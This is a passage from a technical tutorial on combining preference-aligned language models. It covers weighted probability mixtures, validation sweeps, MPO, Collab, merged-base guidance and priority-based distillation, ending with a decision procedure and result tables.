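A developer whose mixture already performs badly needs a remedy before anyone runs that experiment. Correcting the exponents or dividing out the references requires knowing how each component was trained, and neither removes training error. If that information is missing or the error is large, the developer can fit the exponents to measured results, choose among the components' proposals instead of multiplying their probabilities, or train something new.

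### Fitting the weights to measured outcomes

A validation sweep doesn't use any information about how the components were trained. The developer takes a few hundred prompts from the intended use, generates responses at many settings of the exponents, scores them with reward models or human judges, and keeps the best setting. With exponents that sum to one and steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two components, 66 for three and 286 for four. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same growth in merging models' parameters by using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the most promising settings to try next. This method would work for exponents too.

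If a reference is available, the score should include the KL divergence from it. Without this term, the sweep favors settings that earn reward merely by moving further from the reference. The developer should also test the best-scoring setting on fresh prompts, because the best of 66 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

One sweep can serve many users if the components differ only in scale. In the running example with β_1 = 0.5 and β_2 = 2, a sweep at equal preference weights would give exponents near 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then needs exponents in the ratio 0.7 × 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.37 and 0.63. A second sweep at those weights tests the assumption. If it gives clearly different exponents, the components differ in more than scale, and each weighting needs its own fit.

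### Learning the weights without rewards

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, learn the weights from the models' probabilities alone. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization, is for developers who have no preference weights and want to serve the worst-off objective as well as possible. It first normalizes each reward against the reference model:

r̄_i(x, y) = r_i(x, y) − β log E_ρ[exp(r_i(x, y)/β)]

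The subtracted term is β log Z_i(x), so for an ideal component r̄_i is simply β times the log-ratio. MPO then looks for the policy that maximizes the smallest of the regularized objectives, E[r̄_i] − β KL(π‖ρ). Substituting the log-ratio simplifies each of these to

E_π[r̄_i] − β KL(π‖ρ) = −β KL(π‖p_i).

MPO therefore finds the policy whose largest KL divergence from any component, averaged over prompts, is as small as possible.

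The main theorem gives the solution as a plain mixture, ∏ p_i^{w_i} after normalization, with the weights that minimize the average over prompts of

log Z(x, w) = log Σ_y ∏_i p_i(y|x)^{w_i}.

The proof exchanges the order of the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the best policy is the plain mixture and its value is β log Z, so the remaining step is to find the weights that minimize this value.

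The algorithm starts from equal weights. At each step it samples a prompt and several responses from the reference and uses them to estimate the derivative of log Z with respect to each weight. It then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × derivative), with step size η, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The final weights are the average of the weights over all steps. Apart from a term common to all components, the derivative for component i is −KL(mixture‖p_i), so each step shifts weight towards the components furthest from the current mixture.

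Sampling responses from the reference ρ gives a correct estimate of Z only if the code divides each product by ρ(y|x). Wang and colleagues include this division in their formula but omit it from their printed pseudocode. Even with the division, the estimate becomes very noisy when the mixture is far from ρ. If the logarithm of the estimated quantity is roughly normal and the mixture is 5 nats from ρ, a reliable estimate takes on the order of e^10, or 22,000, responses per prompt. Sampling from the mixture and averaging each component's log-probability avoids this problem and needs no reference.

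Neither ρ nor β appears in KL(π‖p_i), so the procedure runs even when both are unknown, but it doesn't correct a mismatch in KL strength. In the running example, MPO's weights are about 0.43 and 0.57, and the mixture is (0.673, 0.208, 0.118). KL(π‖p_i) is then 0.497 nats for each component, but A is still more than three times as likely as B. A strongly trained component lies far from everything else, and MPO treats that distance as a strong preference.

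Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen2.5-7B with three DPO components, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the responses with the reference model's, and the table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties. MaxMin-RLHF applies reinforcement learning to whichever reward is lowest.

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
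| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | Parameter merging, equal weights | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | Parameter merging, equal weights | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum both times, but at β = 0.1 its responses were still less helpful than the reference model's. The comparison has no equal-weight mixture of probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the weights.

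At β = 0.1, the humor component's weight fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness component was already humorous enough to replace it. Their reward model's scores support this, but the GPT judges preferred the harmlessness component's humor to the reference model's in only 46.3% of cases. The formula could also explain the result, because it gives a component zero weight whenever that component is closer to the mixture of the others than they are, however useful it is. A developer should therefore remove such a component and measure what changes before concluding that it is redundant.

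### Selecting among the components' proposals

No choice of weights helps when the problem comes from multiplying the models' probabilities, for example when several models favor different correct programs. *Collab* instead takes each token from one model. Every model proposes ten candidate tokens. For each candidate, the decoder estimates the target reward the response would earn if the same model finished it, then subtracts α times the divergence between that model's next-token probabilities and the reference model's. The decoder picks the candidate with the highest score.

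This removes the dependence on matching KL strengths, since the method doesn't compare log-probabilities across components. But it needs a function for the target reward, such as Σ w_i r_i, and a way to predict that reward from unfinished text. Finishing every candidate once would mean generating about 400,000 tokens for a 200-token response with two components. A trained value function needs less computation but is one more model to train.

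Its theorem limits how much expected target reward the method loses compared with the optimal policy π* for the target:

loss ≤ min_j [δ_j + α KL(π_j‖ρ)] + β KL(π*‖ρ)

The KL divergence inside the brackets is for the next token, and the last one is for the rest of the response. The term δ_j is the largest difference, over all responses, between the target reward and the reward component j was trained on. The proof uses this difference twice, once when moving from the target's optimum to component j and once when moving back, so the bound it actually proves has 2δ_j.

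The bound depends on the best single component, so adding components improves it only if one of the new ones is closer to the target. For example, with rewards (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and equal weights, the target is (1, 1, 0), and δ_j is 1 for both components. The target reward only ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

If each response in the four-response example is a single token, components trained without a KL penalty propose only the first or the second response, each with an average reward of 0, so no selection rule can choose the compromise worth ½. With β = 1, both components give the compromise a probability of 0.287, so it would almost certainly be among the candidates, and an accurate value estimate would select it. Longer responses are less restricted because one component can begin a response that another continues, but each token still has to come from some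 component's proposals.

The experiments used seven setups, each combining two openly available 7-billion-parameter models with a target reward. GPT-4 rated *Collab*'s responses at least as high as those of either component in 55% to 72% of comparisons, even though the components used a strong decoding method guided by the same reward. Another baseline sampled complete responses from the components and kept the one with the highest target reward. *Collab* won or tied against it only 50% of the time in one setup, and may have lost more often than it won there, since ties count as successes. That baseline is far simpler, so it is sensible to try it first. Switching between two similar models performed poorly. The experiments didn't include a plain mixture or a weighted sum of conflicting rewards.

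### Repairing the base model before guiding it

Guided decoding starts from a base model and adjusts its probabilities with a value model V, which predicts how much reward each next token will lead to. The decoder chooses the token that maximizes

π_base(token) · exp(γ V(token)),

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. *Merge and Guide* identifies an incompatibility between the two parts: if the base offers only poor candidates for a user's preferences, guidance can only reorder them. In its test on Reddit summaries, three fixed base models each stayed within a small region of the trade-off between faithfulness and summary quality, however strong the guidance was. Bases adapted to each weighting covered a much wider range.

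This would not happen with an exact value model, because the multiplication can raise any token with a positive probability. In practice, value estimates are probably least reliable for text the base model rarely generates, and a strength high enough to make a rare token likely also magnifies the errors on common ones.

The remedy begins by retraining the components on combined rewards. With two objectives, they are

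h_1 = b r_1 + (1 − b) r_2  and  h_2 = (1 − b) r_1 + b r_2,

with b equal to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Short runs, with a fifth of the training steps, determine which value works best. For a user with weight w_1 on the first objective, the base is a parameter merge with coefficients c_1 = (b + w_1 − 1)/(2b − 1) and c_2 = 1 − c_1. An extra step pushes the merged parameters further away from the fine-tuned starting model. Guidance then comes either from networks trained to predict the final reward, at about 22 GPU-hours each, or from the log-ratio of reward-trained models to their starting model. Merging the value models as well keeps the cost per token independent of the number of objectives.

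The table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area its trade-off curve dominates relative to a fixed poor outcome. A larger hypervolume is better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and good summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 6.22 | 8.22 | 2.02 |
| Parameter merging, single-reward models | 6.05 | 8.54 | 2.05 |
| Merged base, no guidance | 6.87 | 9.46 | 2.56 |
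| Merged base, merged log-ratio guidance | 7.17 | 9.65 | 2.72 |
| Merged base, merged reward-prediction guidance | 7.04 | 10.09 | 2.50 |

With log-ratio guidance, the base alone accounts for 69% to 86% of the improvement over MOD. So training components on combined rewards seems to matter more than guiding them, although nobody tested those components in a plain mixture.

Some of the extra reward may come from weakening the KL penalty. If merging parameters had the same effect as multiplying probabilities, the base would already contain the factor exp(r_w/β). Log-ratio guidance would then multiply the base by exp(γ r_w/β), which is equivalent to reducing the KL strength from β to β/(1 + γ). Hypervolume doesn't account for divergence from the reference, so it can't distinguish this effect from a better balance between objectives.

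The coefficients c_i would also work as exponents for ideal components trained on h_1 and h_2, because Σ c_i h_i equals the user's weighted reward. This would help users near the middle, where the components overlap more than single-reward models do, but it would amplify training errors for users at the extremes. With b = 0.7, a user who wants only the first objective needs exponents of 1.75 and −0.75, which make the variance from independent training errors 3.6 times as large as with a single-reward component.

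The full method requires reward models, new PPO runs and components with the same architecture, so it doesn't work for a set of downloaded models of different sizes. It also needs separately merged parameters for each weighting, whereas a plain mixture can use the same loaded models for every user.

### Training again at low cost

If a mixture works but runs too slowly, a single model can be trained to imitate it. In the training-time realignment described earlier, Zhu and colleagues trained a new model to minimize the KL divergence from its next-token probabilities to the mixture's. This took only 3,200 examples, while the aligned model in the mixture had taken 3,800 GPU-hours to train. The same loss could train a model to imitate a corrected mixture of several components, but they tested only a mixture of one aligned model and its reference.

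The new model learns the teacher's mistakes along with its strengths. Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure with λ = 2, each time replacing the aligned model with the newly trained one. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 37.5% to 29.2% and then 14.6%, and its answers kept getting shorter. This kind of training suits a mixture that has already passed its tests, but it is a poor way to repair a faulty one.

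If the components combine badly, developers can retrain them to be more compatible. Kim and colleagues found two failures when they merged the parameters of models that were each fine-tuned on a single skill. When they merged a mathematics model with a coding model, the score on MATH-500 dropped from about 85 to below 50 as the merge shifted towards code, and no intermediate setting matched both specialists. When they merged a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length, the merged model stopped following the prompt's instruction about which to do. Both problems eased when they trained each model on a mix of 70% its own kind of data and 30% the other's.

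The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats this in rounds. Each round trains the specialists, scores many merges of them, makes the best merge the next starting model, and uses the other scores to choose each specialist's next data mixture. On two base models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average score across mathematics, code and instruction following among the merging methods tested, and it used 70% to 75% of the compute needed to fully train the initial specialists. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the chosen settings also raised the average from 34.1 with an equal merge to 37.5, but the mathematics score fell from 37.0 to 32.0.

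Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between the models' parameters, which isn't a problem when mixing probabilities. Their remedy might still help a mixture by making each component more competent on the text that the others favor, but this hasn't been tested. All their models came from supervised fine-tuning, where splitting the data 70/30 isn't the same as weighting the rewards 70/30, so the formula for c_i doesn't apply.

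*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) combines specialists into one model without exponents for the objectives. The developer ranks the objectives, for instance correctness before brevity. The new model, the student, writes several responses to each prompt, and reward functions check each response against the objectives in order of priority. The specialist for the first objective on which a response falls short becomes the teacher for that response. If the response meets every objective, it produces essentially no update. To prevent lower-priority teachers from undoing progress on higher-priority objectives, the method compares the specialists' log-ratios relative to the student at each token and removes the part of the teacher's log-ratio that opposes those of higher-priority specialists.

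The test used a model with about 30 billion parameters, four specialists and three mathematics competitions. The table shows what percentage of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model each method retained, from highest to lowest priority.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.6 | 88.6 | −6.8 | −2.4 | 28.0 |
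| Without removing conflicts | 54.0 | 69.5 | −18.4 | 4.3 | 39.7 |
| Random choice of teacher | −53.7 | −2.0 | −39.6 | 53.8 | 75.6 |
| Equal parameter merge | 31.4 | 51.6 | −2.3 | 28.7 | 40.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, other rewards only if correct | 57.1 | 55.7 | 3.2 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

The method protects the top two objectives but largely sacrifices verification and efficiency, which a strict ranking allows. The best specialist was only about four points more accurate than the starting model, so the accuracy percentages make small differences look large. The 90.6% also has a standard error of 15 points, and the four-specialist result comes from a single training run.

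This kind of distillation needs reward functions for all the objectives and the full output probabilities of every specialist, but not their references or KL strengths. Once the specialists existed, it took 80 steps, compared with 300 for the reinforcement-learning runs. It produces one model with one fixed ranking, so a user can't adjust the balance later. Jang and colleagues also describe two related methods. MOPD assigns teachers by the prompt's domain, and they list DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. SMOPD is closer to mixing because it trains on a token-level mixture of all the teachers and a reward signal.

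### A decision procedure

The cheapest checks come first, because they can make the rest unnecessary.

1. Give one component all the weight and decode greedily. The output must match that component running alone. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code or the tokenizer.
2. Compare each component with its starting checkpoint, or a close relative, on its own objective. Replace any that brings no improvement. If the replacement is a new DPO model with limited capacity, such as a small adapter, AuxDPO is worth considering.
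3. Establish each component's reference, training method and KL penalty, and measure the spread of its log-ratios if the reference is available.
4. Find out whether a program, a reward model or a panel of people can score the objectives. If so, fit the exponents at two different weightings and compare the results.
5. Ask how many different weightings users need. If one is enough, retraining on the weighted reward may cost less over time than running several models for every response.

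| Finding | Remedy | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| References known, components close to ideal | Correct the exponents or divide out the references | Reference checkpoints |
| History unknown, objectives measurable | Validation sweep | A few hundred prompts and a way to score them |
| History unknown, objectives not measurable | MPO's weights as a starting point | The components' probabilities |
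| No setting of the exponents works, components can't be retrained | Keep the best complete response, then try *Collab* | A target reward and more computation per response |
| No setting works, components can be retrained | Components trained on combined rewards | Reward models and a shared checkpoint |
| All users share one ranking of objectives | Distillation by priority | Reward functions and the specialists' probabilities |
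| The mixture works but is too slow | Train one model on its logits | Prompts and a short training run |

Some mixtures are not worth fixing. The clearest sign is a loss of fluency, such as repeated words, stray fragments, or claims that appear in neither the prompt nor any component's answer. Exponents above 1 or below 0 are the most likely cause, so the developer should first bring them back between 0 and 1. If the text is still worse than every component's, the models probably disagree too much from token to token, and choosing between their complete responses is safer than mixing them.

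Even an ideal mixture can earn less weighted reward than one of its components, so a low score doesn't prove that the mixture is faulty. With a shared reference and β, however, an ideal mixture can't do worse than any component on the regularized objective, so a mixture that does has a fault worth looking for. If a mixture still scores below every component on weighted reward after correction, it should be replaced by the best component. The test set has to be large enough to detect these differences. With 164 problems, as in CodexEval, the difference between scores of 22% and 26% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and with 1,000 problems it would be about 1.9.

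The last sign is that changing the weight, say from 0.2 to 0.8, barely changes the responses. The components may be nearly identical, or one may have such a large spread that it dominates at both settings. Rescaling the exponents by the spreads fixes the second problem. If the responses still barely change, the developer can drop the component that makes no difference and save the compute needed to run it.
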